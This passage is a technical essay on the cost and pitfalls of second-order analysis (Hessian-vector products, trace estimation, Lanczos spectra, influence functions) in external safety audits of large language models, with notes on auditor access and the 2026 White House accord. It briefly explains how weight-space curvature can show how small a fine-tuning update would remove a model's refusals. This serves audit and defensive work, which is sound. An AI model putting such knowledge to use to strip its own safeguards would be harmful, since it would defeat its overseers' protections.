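# Budgeting second-order analysis in safety audits of large models

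## What second-order analysis measures and what an audit pays for

Second-order analysis studies how a neural network's loss curves as its weights or inputs change. The loss measures how badly the network predicts, and the weights are the numbers adjusted during training, of which a large language model has billions. First-order methods use only the slope of the loss, while second-order methods also use the rate at which the slope changes. Safety auditors can use this extra information to investigate where a behaviour came from in the training data, whether a model has memorised text, and how easily its safeguards can be undone. The analysis is expensive, and most of it needs access that outside auditors rarely get.

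### Gradient and Hessian

Take a model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, and this loss:

L = 4.5w₁² + 4w₁w₂ + 1.5w₂²

At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, the loss is 10. The gradient, which lists the first derivative for each weight, is (9w₁ + 4w₂, 4w₁ + 3w₂) = (13, 7). If w₁ rises by 0.1, the predicted loss from the gradient alone is 11.3, a rise of 1.3. The true value is 11.345. Curvature accounts for the remaining 0.045, which equals ½ × 9 × 0.1².

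That 9 is one entry of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose rows in this example are (9, 4) and (4, 3). The 9 is the rate at which the slope along w₁ changes as w₁ moves, and the 4 beside it is the rate at which the same slope changes as w₂ moves.

Curvature depends on direction. The lowest point of this loss is at (0, 0). A step of length 1 from there in the direction (2, 1) raises the loss by 5.5, while a step of the same length in the direction (1, −2) raises it by only 0.5. These two directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian, and the curvatures along them, 11 and 1, are its eigenvalues. In a real network the Hessian also varies from point to point, and some eigenvalues can be negative, so the loss curves downwards in those directions.

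The Hessian of a model with 70 billion weights has 4.9 × 10²¹ entries. At two bytes each, they would fill about ten zettabytes, so nobody writes out the matrix. Practitioners instead use Hessian-vector products, which give the Hessian multiplied by a chosen vector without forming the matrix.

### Which object answers which audit question

Curvature over the weights gives some indication of how much someone could alter a model before a safeguard fails. Developers and customers routinely alter weights by fine-tuning a model on new data or rounding its weights to save memory. If the loss on a set of refusals rises steeply in some direction, a small update in that direction may be enough to remove the refusals.

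The input Hessian describes curvature as the prompt varies and the weights stay fixed. Text is discrete, so the derivatives are taken with respect to the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of text inside the model. An auditor would use this matrix to judge whether a slight change of prompt could flip an answer when the gradient alone does not reveal the risk. Unusual curvature around a training example is also a possible sign of memorisation.

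To trace a behaviour to its training data, the auditor needs to multiply a gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Suppose that training has settled at (0, 0) in the example above, and that two training documents have the gradients (2, 1) and (1, −2). These are equally long, so a first-order comparison by length would rate the documents as equally important. If a document counted for slightly more in training, the weights would shift by an amount proportional to the inverse Hessian times the document's gradient, which is the core of the influence function. For (2, 1) the product is (2/11, 1/11). For (1, −2) it is (1, −2), which is eleven times as long because the loss curves much less in that direction. The calculation is therefore sensitive to errors in small eigenvalues. An estimate of 0.1 instead of 1 for the smaller eigenvalue would have made the second document's calculated influence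 ten times larger.

### Retraining as the yardstick

The most direct way to check such an estimate is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without one document and comparing the two models. Two runs on identical data produce slightly different models if they start from different random weights or take the data in a different order, and removing one document among billions may change the model less than this random variation does. A reliable check therefore takes many runs for every document.

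Park and colleagues proposed removing data in bulk instead, in *TRAK* (2023), and their linear datamodeling score (LDS) has become a common measure of accuracy for training data attribution, the family of methods that score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) sets out the procedure. The researcher draws M random subsets of the training data, each holding the same fraction of it, and trains the model R times on every subset with different random seeds. For a given query, such as one test prompt, this yields the average real output F(S) for each subset S. The attribution method supplies a prediction G(S), the sum of its scores for the documents in S. Then, over Q queries,

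LDS = (1/Q) Σ correlation(rank of G(S), rank of F(S))

A score of 1 means that the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means that its order was unrelated to the true order. A method that ranks four subsets correctly except for swapping the middle two scores 0.8. The 2024 paper used 100 subsets and up to 2,000 queries.

Noise in the ground truth can lower a score. In *TRAK*, scores were lower when the researchers trained one model on each subset than when they averaged five, because the ground truth was noisier. This makes it hard to compare scores from papers that used different numbers of runs. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) offers a correction for this noise, though its conversion to the usual rank-based score assumes that predictions and outcomes are jointly Gaussian.

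The bigger limitation for an auditor is that rank correlation ignores the size of effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions. A method could therefore score 1 and still be wrong by a factor of ten about how much a dangerous behaviour would weaken if the company deleted the offending documents. Adding up the scores of individual documents also misses interactions, such as two documents that are dangerous only in combination.

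### Who audits, and with what access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes an audit of a leading AI developer as outside verification of the company's safety and security claims and an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Unlike ordinary outside testers, auditors have secure access to non-public information.

Small specialist organisations do much of this work today. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, have begun to receive "employee-like access". It also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also test models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable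 internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. This is more access than evaluators have usually had, but they cannot compute gradients from a model's reasoning text.

Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box access includes its weights, gradients or activations (the internal signals it computes on the way to an answer). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, put a grey-box band in between, with output probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on custom data. Full access to gradients appears only in their white-box category. The tools differ in what else they need:

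| Tool | Model access | Training data | Intermediate checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature over weights | Gradients over the weights | A representative sample | No |
| Curvature over inputs | Gradients over the embeddings | Only for memorisation checks | No |
| Inverse Hessian times a gradient | Gradients over the weights | Every candidate document, plus a sample for the curvature | No |
| Attribution that retraces the training run | Gradients over the weights | Every candidate document | Yes |
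| Leave-one-out retraining and LDS | The full training set-up | All of it | No |

Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in training. A company that has not kept them cannot supply them later at a reasonable cost.

Training data may be harder to obtain than gradients. Charnock and colleagues grade its disclosure by level. The lowest level is a list of excluded topics and sources, an intermediate level covers the share of dual-use material, and the highest is a full account of how the company assembled its datasets. Only the highest level includes controlled querying of the data. Influence functions need at least that much access because they require a gradient for each suspected document.

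A company can run the calculation on its own servers and return the results, so the auditor does not need to hold the weights. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of interface, or on-site work, because someone with unrestricted access to gradients may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. Secure hardware could protect both the company and the auditor, but Brundage and colleagues report that a trial involving Anthropic and UK AISI had so far covered only small, non-production systems.

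Brundage and colleagues also sort audits into four assurance levels, with rough prices that they call very uncertain. A level 1 audit takes weeks to a few months, relies mainly on black-box access and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Level 2 adds grey-box access and subsets of the training data, takes months and might cost $1 million or more. Level 3 provides white-box access to all models, along with the training data, runs for years and could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Most second-order analysis would fall under level 3, which is not yet a routine service, though a company could still grant access to gradients for one narrow question in a cheaper audit.

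Auditors also have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

### The White House accord

American policy now includes a role for outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The commitments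 are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce them.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed on some with the companies, which now include SpaceX in place of xAI (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. None of these dates requires the auditors to finish anything, and the minimum standards apply to the companies' own controls, not to the conduct of audits.

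Press accounts of the accord and the December statement mention no audit method or level of access. Under the statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, the auditor will "monitor model safety". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly objects that the accord also does not specify who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, though Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments.

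Some texts outside the accord are more specific but carry less force. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees. That would probably cover gradients, at least where the company's own risk assessors can compute them. The EU code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues complain, does not define it in practical terms. An auditor who signs on before 31 December and expects to need gradients, training documents or old checkpoints should therefore write access to them into the contract.

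### Compute, memory, access and staff time

A budget for second-order analysis covers those negotiations as well as compute, memory and staff time. France's national institute for AI evaluation, INESIA, works from a similar list of scarce resources. According to UK AISI's summary, INESIA advises first establishing whether a result is relevant to a decision.

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, or weights, and each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100. Computing a gradient takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, two to run the model forwards and four to work back through it. These are round assumptions, and a real system could differ from them severalfold.

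Each token then takes 4.2 × 10¹¹ operations, and one GPU-hour (an hour on one such processor) covers about 3.4 million tokens. Computing gradients for a billion tokens of suspect training data takes roughly 290 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on a server with eight processors. Retraining takes about 290,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens of training data, and leave-one-out retraining needs that much to test a single document with a single seed. An LDS measurement with 100 half-size subsets would take about 15 million GPU-hours per trillion tokens, and five times that with five runs per subset. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on much smaller models, and applying those scores to a model of this size is extrapolation.

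Memory can run out before compute does. At two bytes per number, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes, and a single gradient takes another 140. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the weights and one gradient requires four of them, not counting activations. Storing uncompressed gradients for 10,000 documents would take 1.4 petabytes.

Both the auditor and the developer have to commit staff time. The auditor needs people who can implement these methods on an unfamiliar system and recognise numerical failures. The developer has to build the secure interface, supervise its use and answer questions, often in the weeks before a release. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have nobody with experience of such safeguards, or that the people who have it may be too busy to help.

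## Measuring curvature with Hessian-vector products

Nearly all curvature measurements on large models consist of repeated Hessian-vector products (HVPs). One HVP measures how fast the gradient changes as the weights move in a chosen direction. It usually takes two to three times as much compute as a gradient, regardless of model size. An auditor can estimate the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues with a few dozen HVPs, and their distribution with a few dozen to a few hundred.

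### Exact products

The two-weight loss in the previous section has the gradient (9w₁ + 4w₂, 4w₁ + 3w₂). To multiply its Hessian by the vector v = (2, 1), first take the product of the gradient and v:

2(9w₁ + 4w₂) + 1(4w₁ + 3w₂) = 22w₁ + 11w₂

The dot product of the gradient and v is a single number for any given weights, like a loss, so the software can differentiate it in the same way. The result, (22, 11), is the Hessian times v, calculated without needing the Hessian's four entries.

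Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, derived the same result differently, using an operator, R, that gives the rate of change of any quantity as the weights move along v. Applying R to the weights gives v, and applying it to the gradient gives the HVP. A programmer can therefore compute the HVP by applying the ordinary rules of differentiation to each line of the gradient calculation. For a loss of w⁴, the gradient is 4w³, and R turns it into 12w²v. Pearlmutter estimated that this takes about as much computation as one gradient evaluation, in addition to computing the gradient itself.

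Hessian-vector products (HVPs) are somewhat slower in real software. In a benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, an HVP took two to three times as long as a gradient in JAX, but four to five times as long in PyTorch for two transformer models. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts matrix multiplications instead of measuring time. Each linear layer needs about nine for an exact HVP and three for a gradient.

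Memory is a bigger obstacle. PyTorch's fast routines for attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, cannot be differentiated twice. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that the standard fallback ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens on a single attention layer with an 80-gigabyte processor, while the paper's replacement routine reached 262,144 tokens in the same test. On complete models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters, the new routine was 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the best exact alternative. Exact HVPs on long texts are therefore becoming more practical, but nobody has yet shown this routine working on models as large as those auditors care about most.

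Splitting a model across processors causes a separate problem. *HessFormer* (Granziol, 2025) explains that the usual training systems exchange gradients outside the record of operations that a second differentiation has to follow. HessFormer avoids this by putting whole layers on different processors, but only one processor then works at a time, so seven of the eight in a server are idle.

### Finite differences

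An auditor can avoid the second differentiation altogether by moving the weights a short distance ε along v, computing the gradient, and doing the same in the opposite direction:

Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss. At w = (1, 1), with ε = 0.1 and v = (2, 1), the two gradients are (15.2, 8.1) and (10.8, 5.9). Their difference is (4.4, 2.2), and dividing by 0.2 gives (22, 11) again. The method takes two gradient passes, one at each point, and any training system can already perform them.

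The answer is exact here only because the loss is quadratic. For L = w⁴ at w = 1, the true second derivative is 12, and a central difference with a step of 0.1 gives 12.04. A one-sided difference reuses the gradient at w, so it needs only one new pass per HVP, but it gives 13.24 with the same step.

A smaller step reduces this error but increases rounding error. Suppose the computer rounds each gradient to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits. A step of 0.1 then gives a curvature estimate of 11.95. At 0.001 the estimate drops to 7.8, and at 0.0001 the two gradients round to the same number, so the measured curvature is zero.

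Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, bound the total error by the sum of these effects:

error ≤ (ε²/6) × F + (roughly) (u/ε) × G

The total error in a finite-difference Hessian-vector product is smallest when the step size ε is near the cube root of uG/F, where u is the relative precision of the arithmetic, G is the size of the gradient and F is the size of a fourth-derivative term. If F and G are of similar size, the best step in 32-bit arithmetic is between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², with a typical error of 10⁻⁵. In bfloat16, the best step is about 0.1 and the error is about 10⁻².

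### The sharded algorithm

What makes finite differences attractive for large models is that they fit the way developers already train them. Under fully sharded data parallelism, each processor permanently stores only a slice, or shard, of the weights. Granziol and Juarev's algorithm, published in February 2026, works within that arrangement:

1. Each processor adds ε times its own slice of v to its own slice of the weights.
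2. The system runs through the chosen data and accumulates the gradient as it would in training.
3. Each processor subtracts 2ε times its slice of v, and the system runs through the same data again, this time subtracting the gradients.
4. Each processor restores its weights and divides its slice of the accumulated result by 2ε and by the total weight of the data.

The processors exchange only the data needed for two ordinary gradients, plus a few single numbers. Only the weights may differ between the two passes. At a step of 10⁻³, the division multiplies any gradient difference from another source by 500, so dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, has to be off or identical in both passes.

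Granziol and Juarev report that their finite-difference method takes 22 seconds per HVP on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using one server with eight processors, while HessFormer takes 90. They call this a fourfold gain, but their method processed 80 sequences per batch and HessFormer 32. If each time covers one batch and the sequences are equally long, the gain per sequence is about tenfold. Neither figure shows that finite differences are inherently that much faster than exact products, because HessFormer leaves most processors idle. By operation count, an exact product takes about as much computation as three gradients, and a finite difference about as much as two.

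The algorithm also scales reasonably well. Going from one processor to eight made it 5.7 times faster on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Adding a second server cut the time for the 32-billion-parameter model from 9.4 to 5.2 seconds, even with a slightly larger batch.

### Hutchinson's trace estimator

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. If someone adds independent random noise of variance σ² to every weight, the loss rises on average by about σ²/2 times the Hessian's trace. Computing the diagonal entry by entry would take one HVP per weight, which is infeasible for a large model.

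Hutchinson's estimator uses random vectors, or probes. The auditor draws a vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, computes Hv, and takes the product of v and Hv, written vᵀHv. In this product each off-diagonal entry of the Hessian comes multiplied by two independent random numbers, so its contribution averages to zero. Each diagonal entry comes multiplied by a square whose average is 1. The mean over many probes therefore approaches the trace. In the two-weight example, with entries of +1 or −1, the probe (1, 1) gives 20 and (1, −1) gives 4. The other two possible probes repeat these values, and the average is 12, which is 11 + 1. (Girard used the method before Hutchinson, whose own abstract cites the earlier work, as *The Lanczos algorithm for matrix functions* (2024) points out.)

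With m probes drawn from a Gaussian distribution, the variance of the estimate is

2‖H‖²_F / m

where ‖H‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries and also the sum of its squared eigenvalues. In the example it is 122, so a single Gaussian probe has a standard deviation of 15.6 around a trace of 12. *Global Lanczos with stochastic error correction for trace estimation of matrix functions* (2026) also gives the formula for entries of +1 or −1, in which the diagonal drops out. That leaves a standard deviation of 8 in the example. *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* (2026) accordingly advises against Gaussian probes when the trace is all one wants. The gain may be small in a large network, though. If an eigenvector spreads over millions of weights, it adds very little to any one diagonal entry.

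For a standard error of 5%, the number of Gaussian probes is 2‖H‖²_F divided by the square of 5% of the trace. Whether that is affordable depends mostly on the negative eigenvalues:

| Eigenvalues | Trace | ‖H‖²_F | Probes for 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of 100 and a million of 0.001 | 2,000 | 100,001 | 20 |
| The same, plus ten of −95 | 1,050 | 190,251 | 138 |
| The same as the first row, plus ten of −195 | 50 | 480,251 | about 154,000 |

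Positive and negative curvature cancel in the trace, but both add to the variance of its estimate, so the number of probes needed for a given percentage error grows without limit as the trace approaches zero. For this reason, *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) calls a relative error bound unrealistic for matrices with eigenvalues of both signs. An auditor would do better to set an absolute error bound, such as the largest rise in loss that would not matter. Even with a standard error of 5%, about one estimate in three will be off by more than 5%.

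‖H‖²_F is not known in advance, but the probes provide an estimate without extra computation, because the average squared length of Hv is exactly ‖H‖²_F. In the two-weight example, the products are (13, 7) and (5, 1), with squared lengths of 218 and 26 and an average of 122. If ten equal eigenvalues dominate, as in the first row of the table, five probes give the norm to within about 20%, which is accurate enough to decide whether to go on.

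A few large eigenvalues cause nearly all the variance in these examples, so it may help to measure them separately. The Hutch++ algorithm uses some of its HVPs to find the dominant directions, computes their share of the trace exactly, and applies Hutchinson's estimator to the rest. For the second row of the table, this might take about 50 HVPs instead of 138. However, the auditor would have to store the dominant directions, and for a 70-billion-parameter model each one takes 280 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers.

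Studies disagree about how much negative curvature an auditor should expect. In *WinQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found positive and negative eigenvalues in comparable proportions while training a Llama model of about one billion parameters with weights rounded to between one and three bits. Cai and colleagues found persistent negative curvature in every language model they trained, up to 787 million parameters, but the most negative eigenvalue was generally less than a tenth the size of the largest positive one. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million parameters and found that the negative eigenvalues were as large as the positive ones at a moderate batch size, and larger at a large batch size. The last two studies measured a Hessian rescaled by the optimiser's step sizes, which rare tokens can distort. Cai and colleagues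 filtered such tokens out of their data, which may explain part of the disagreement. It would be unwise to budget for 20 probes on the assumption that cancellation is negligible.

### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

A trace of 1,050 could come from a thousand moderate eigenvalues or from a few huge ones of opposite sign. To tell these apart, an auditor needs the spectrum, meaning the eigenvalues and how many lie near each value. The usual way to estimate it is stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

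The Lanczos algorithm starts from a random vector q₁ of length 1 and computes Hq₁. The dot product of q₁ and Hq₁ is α₁, the curvature along q₁. Subtracting α₁q₁ from Hq₁ leaves a remainder at right angles to q₁. Dividing this remainder by its length, β₁, gives the next vector, q₂. Each later step works the same way, but subtracts the components along the two most recent vectors. After k steps and k HVPs, the auditor has a small k-by-k matrix with the α values on its diagonal and the β values on either side of it. An ordinary computer can find this matrix's eigenvalues, known as Ritz values, almost instantly.

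In the two-weight example, let q₁ = (1, 0). Then Hq₁ is (9, 4), so α₁ = 9 and the remainder is (0, 4). This gives β₁ = 4 and q₂ = (0, 1), and one more HVP gives α₂ = 3. The small matrix has the rows (9, 4) and (4, 3). Its eigenvalues, 11 and 1, are exactly those of H because a two-weight model needs only two steps. In a large model the Ritz values are approximations, and those for the most extreme eigenvalues usually become accurate first.

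Each Ritz value also has a weight, which estimates the share of all eigenvalues that lie near it. The weight is the square of the first entry of the corresponding eigenvector of the small matrix. In the example, the weights are 0.8 for 11 and 0.2 for 1, although each is one of two eigenvalues and so has a true share of a half. This error comes from the choice of starting vector, and the method reduces it by averaging over several random starts, which is why it is called stochastic. Multiplying α₁ by the number of model parameters gives one sample for Hutchinson's estimator, so ten Lanczos runs also provide ten samples for estimating the trace.

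Averaging over random starts matters less in large models. Meterez and colleagues found that a single start was enough to resolve the spectrum of their 150-million-parameter model, and that the number of steps limited the resolution. By their rule of thumb, k steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/k² of the largest, so 10 steps would reach about 1/100 of the largest eigenvalue and 50 steps about 1/2,500. When there is strong curvature of both signs, the method has to find both ends of the spectrum first, which roughly halves the effective number of steps. Fifty steps would then reach only about 1/600.

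### Numerical failures

A bad step size can make a model look safer than it is. Granziol and Juarev varied the step size ε on Pythia-160M, a small open model, using text from its training set. Between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, a few eigenvalues were well separated from the rest. At 10⁻⁵ and at 10⁻², these outliers disappeared and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. Someone who had tried only 10⁻⁵ or only 10⁻² could have concluded that no direction in weight space had unusually high curvature.

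The finite difference equals the average of the HVP over the segment between the two points. If the curvature is sharp only over a short distance, a large step averages it with flatter surroundings. If the step is very small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the gradients. The working range of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ meets the theoretical range of 10⁻³ to 10⁻² only at 10⁻³, probably because the theoretical figure assumes that F and G are of similar size. Because of the cube root, an F a thousand times larger than G would make the best step ten times smaller.

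Rounding in the weights is another risk, and it grows with model size. A vector of length 1 spread evenly over 70 billion weights has entries of about 4 × 10⁻⁶, so a step of 10⁻⁴ would move each weight by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Near a typical weight of, say, 0.02, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so the change would be lost to rounding. Rounding could also explain the failure at 10⁻⁵ on Pythia-160M. Granziol and Juarev found the same working range on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, but an auditor should not assume it holds at 70 billion. The safe course is to run ten Lanczos steps at each of 10⁻⁴, 3 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³ and accept the outliers only if they agree.

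Low precision adds noise even at a good step size, which can blur the outliers or make the bulk too wide. Storing the Lanczos vectors in bfloat16 made little difference in Granziol and Juarev's tests, apart from slight broadening near a step size of 10⁻³. Meterez and colleagues, who ran 1,200 Lanczos steps, lost accuracy when they stored theirs in a 16-bit format. Sixteen bits are probably adequate for the outliers but not for the small eigenvalues that only long runs reach. A quick way to check the noise is to compute uᵀHv and vᵀHu for two random vectors u and v. The Hessian is symmetric, so the two values should be equal, and the gap between them shows how noisy the HVPs are.

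The third failure is loss of orthogonality. In exact arithmetic, every Lanczos vector is orthogonal to all earlier ones. Rounding errors gradually destroy this property, and the method then finds the same directions again and returns duplicate eigenvalues, known as ghosts. Granziol saw several after 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and recommends staying below 20. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy at around 100 steps.

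Ghosts leave the overall shape of the spectrum roughly intact, but they waste HVPs and make one steep direction look like several. They can often be identified by their weights, since a genuine single eigenvalue should have a weight of roughly one divided by the number of parameters and a ghost may have far less. Re-orthogonalisation reliably prevents ghosts by storing all the earlier vectors and subtracting any component along them at every step. For the 150-million-parameter model, this took about 750 gigabytes across 16 H100s. Fifty vectors for a 70-billion-parameter model would take 14 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, or half that in bfloat16.

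### Spectra of the largest models

Granziol used ten Lanczos steps to estimate the Hessian spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. On Wikipedia text, the Ritz values ranged from about −82,000 to 21,000, but nearly all the spectral weight was close to zero. Large negative eigenvalues are surprising in a trained model because they mark directions in which the loss curves steeply downwards.

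At least one of the reported values is doubtful. On news text, the two most negative values are about −72,200 and −71,500. One eigenvalue in 70 billion should have a weight of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹, but the second value has a weight of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵, roughly 10,000 times too small, so it is probably a ghost. The Wikipedia run also has a close pair at the negative end, at −82,200 and −81,400, though their weights are plausible for real eigenvalues. There is no way to be sure which values are real without re-orthogonalisation.

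Granziol and Juarev also estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. They believe this is the first such estimate for a language model of that scale. It too shows very large negative eigenvalues. They suggest this is because the model has not memorised the text, so its loss could still fall quickly in some directions. An experiment in *HessFormer* offers some support. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the negative eigenvalues disappeared as the sample of the model's training data grew, but large ones persisted on text from another source.

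The 120-billion-parameter result is better evidence that the calculation can run than that the resulting spectrum is accurate. Granziol and Juarev took only ten Lanczos steps, used sequences of 64 tokens, and did not re-orthogonalise. Ten steps cannot resolve eigenvalues much smaller than a hundredth of the largest, and 64 tokens is shorter than many single prompts, let alone a conversation in which a safeguard might fail. They lacked the resources to vary the amount of data, so sampling noise may have widened the spectrum in both directions. They also do not know what data OpenAI used to train the model, and they call the plot "only indicative".

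They argue that with so few iterations the numerical errors should be too small to distort the results. But the theorem behind this assumes that the errors are unbiased and independent from one iteration to the next, and the error from too large a finite-difference step is neither unbiased nor independent. Their finite-difference step was 10⁻⁴, which, spread evenly over 120 billion weights, would change each by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If they stored the weights in 32 bits or fewer, many may not have changed at all in the first HVP.

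These doubts concern the spectrum, not the HVP itself, which has other uses. In the same paper, for example, Granziol and Juarev use it to test the layer-by-layer approximations that methods using less compute rely on.

### Pricing the measurements

The prices below rest on the previous section's assumptions for a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same operation count that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, use for training. A gradient over one million tokens then takes 0.29 GPU-hours. The other prices follow from the number of gradient passes:

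| Measurement on one million tokens | HVPs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One HVP by finite differences | 1 | 0.6 |
| One exact HVP, at three gradients | 1 | 0.9 |
| Step-size check, three runs of 10 Lanczos steps | 30 | 18 |
| Trace, 20 probes | 20 | 12 |
| Trace, 138 probes | 138 | 80 |
| One Lanczos run of 50 steps | 50 | 29 |
| Ten Lanczos runs of 50 steps | 500 | 290 |

All rows except the second assume finite differences. Granziol and Juarev's timings suggest that these estimates are about right. One HVP on their 32-billion-parameter model took 9.36 seconds on eight processors for 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Scaled to 70 billion parameters and a million tokens, that is 0.7 GPU-hours per HVP. A poor implementation can take far longer. Granziol reports about 24 GPU-hours per HVP for the 70-billion-parameter runs with HessFormer, though not necessarily on the same number of tokens.

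Even the row that needs the most compute is small by the standards of an audit. It takes as much compute as calculating gradients for a billion tokens of suspect training data, or about 18 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Memory is the tighter limit. In 16-bit numbers, the weights, one gradient and two Lanczos vectors take 560 of the 640 gigabytes on one server. A 50-step run with re-orthogonalisation needs another 7 to 14 terabytes, most of which would have to go to disk. Staff will also need time to adapt the code to the developer's system. HessFormer has a research-only licence, which a commercial auditor should check before relying on it.

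Ten Lanczos runs are probably more than most audits need. If one random start is enough, as it was for Meterez and colleagues, an audit needs only a single 50-step run, which takes 29 GPU-hours, and could use the time saved to repeat it on different data. It is still unclear how much the data matter. Meterez and colleagues saw no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and Granziol and Juarev found little change with 30 times as much data, both on small models. In *HessFormer*, however, the size and source of the sample considerably changed the spectrum of a 12-billion-parameter model. It is therefore an assumption that one million tokens are enough, and repeating a ten-step run on two million would test it in about 12 GPU-hours.

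An auditor who only wants to track the steepest curvature over time may not need HVPs. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026), from Meta, describes direct measurement of the largest eigenvalue as prohibitive for large language models. It proposes a substitute that needs less compute and applies it to models of up to 7 billion parameters. "Prohibitive" is a fair description of repeating the direct measurement at hundreds of checkpoints, but the figures above suggest it is too strong for a single measurement.

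## Approximating the inverse Hessian with K-FAC and EK-FAC

An HVP gives the change in the gradient when the weights move a short distance. To trace a behaviour to training data, an auditor needs the reverse calculation, which gives how the weights would move in response to a document's gradient. This is the inverse-Hessian-vector product (IHVP), and nobody can compute it exactly for a large model. The usual approximation, EK-FAC, replaces the Hessian with a simpler matrix that can be inverted one layer at a time. Fitting it to a 70-billion-parameter model takes an affordable number of GPU-hours, in the tens, but also requires more than a terabyte of memory, which may exceed the audit's budget.

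### Why nobody inverts the Hessian directly

Apart from its sign and scale, the influence of a training document on a behaviour is

influence = g_qᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

where g_q is the gradient of the behaviour (the query) and g_d is the gradient of the loss on the document. The Hessian is symmetric, so the auditor can multiply its inverse by the query's gradient once and then take a dot product with the gradient of each document. A search through a million documents therefore needs one IHVP per query, not a million.

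Inverting a matrix with n rows takes on the order of n³ operations. For the Hessian of a model with 70 billion weights, that is 3.4 × 10³² operations, which would take one processor about 27 billion years even if it could store the matrix. The inverse also does not exist if any eigenvalue is zero, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of the influence along its direction. The methods below therefore invert G + λI, where G is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix (GGN), a substitute for the Hessian with no negative eigenvalues, and λ is a small positive number called the damping.

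### Iterative solvers

An iterative solver approximates the vector x that satisfies (G + λI)x = v, where v is the query's gradient. It starts with a guess and improves it using only matrix-vector products. The standard method for such problems is conjugate gradient, in which each new direction is chosen so that it does not undo earlier progress. This method relies on every product coming from the same matrix, so each iteration has to run through the whole data sample, and it works poorly with small random batches.

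LiSSA, the algorithm that the first influence-function studies of neural networks used, tolerates batches. It extends the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … from numbers to matrices. Each iteration corrects the current guess by a fraction α of the remaining error:

x ← x − α[(G + λI)x − v]

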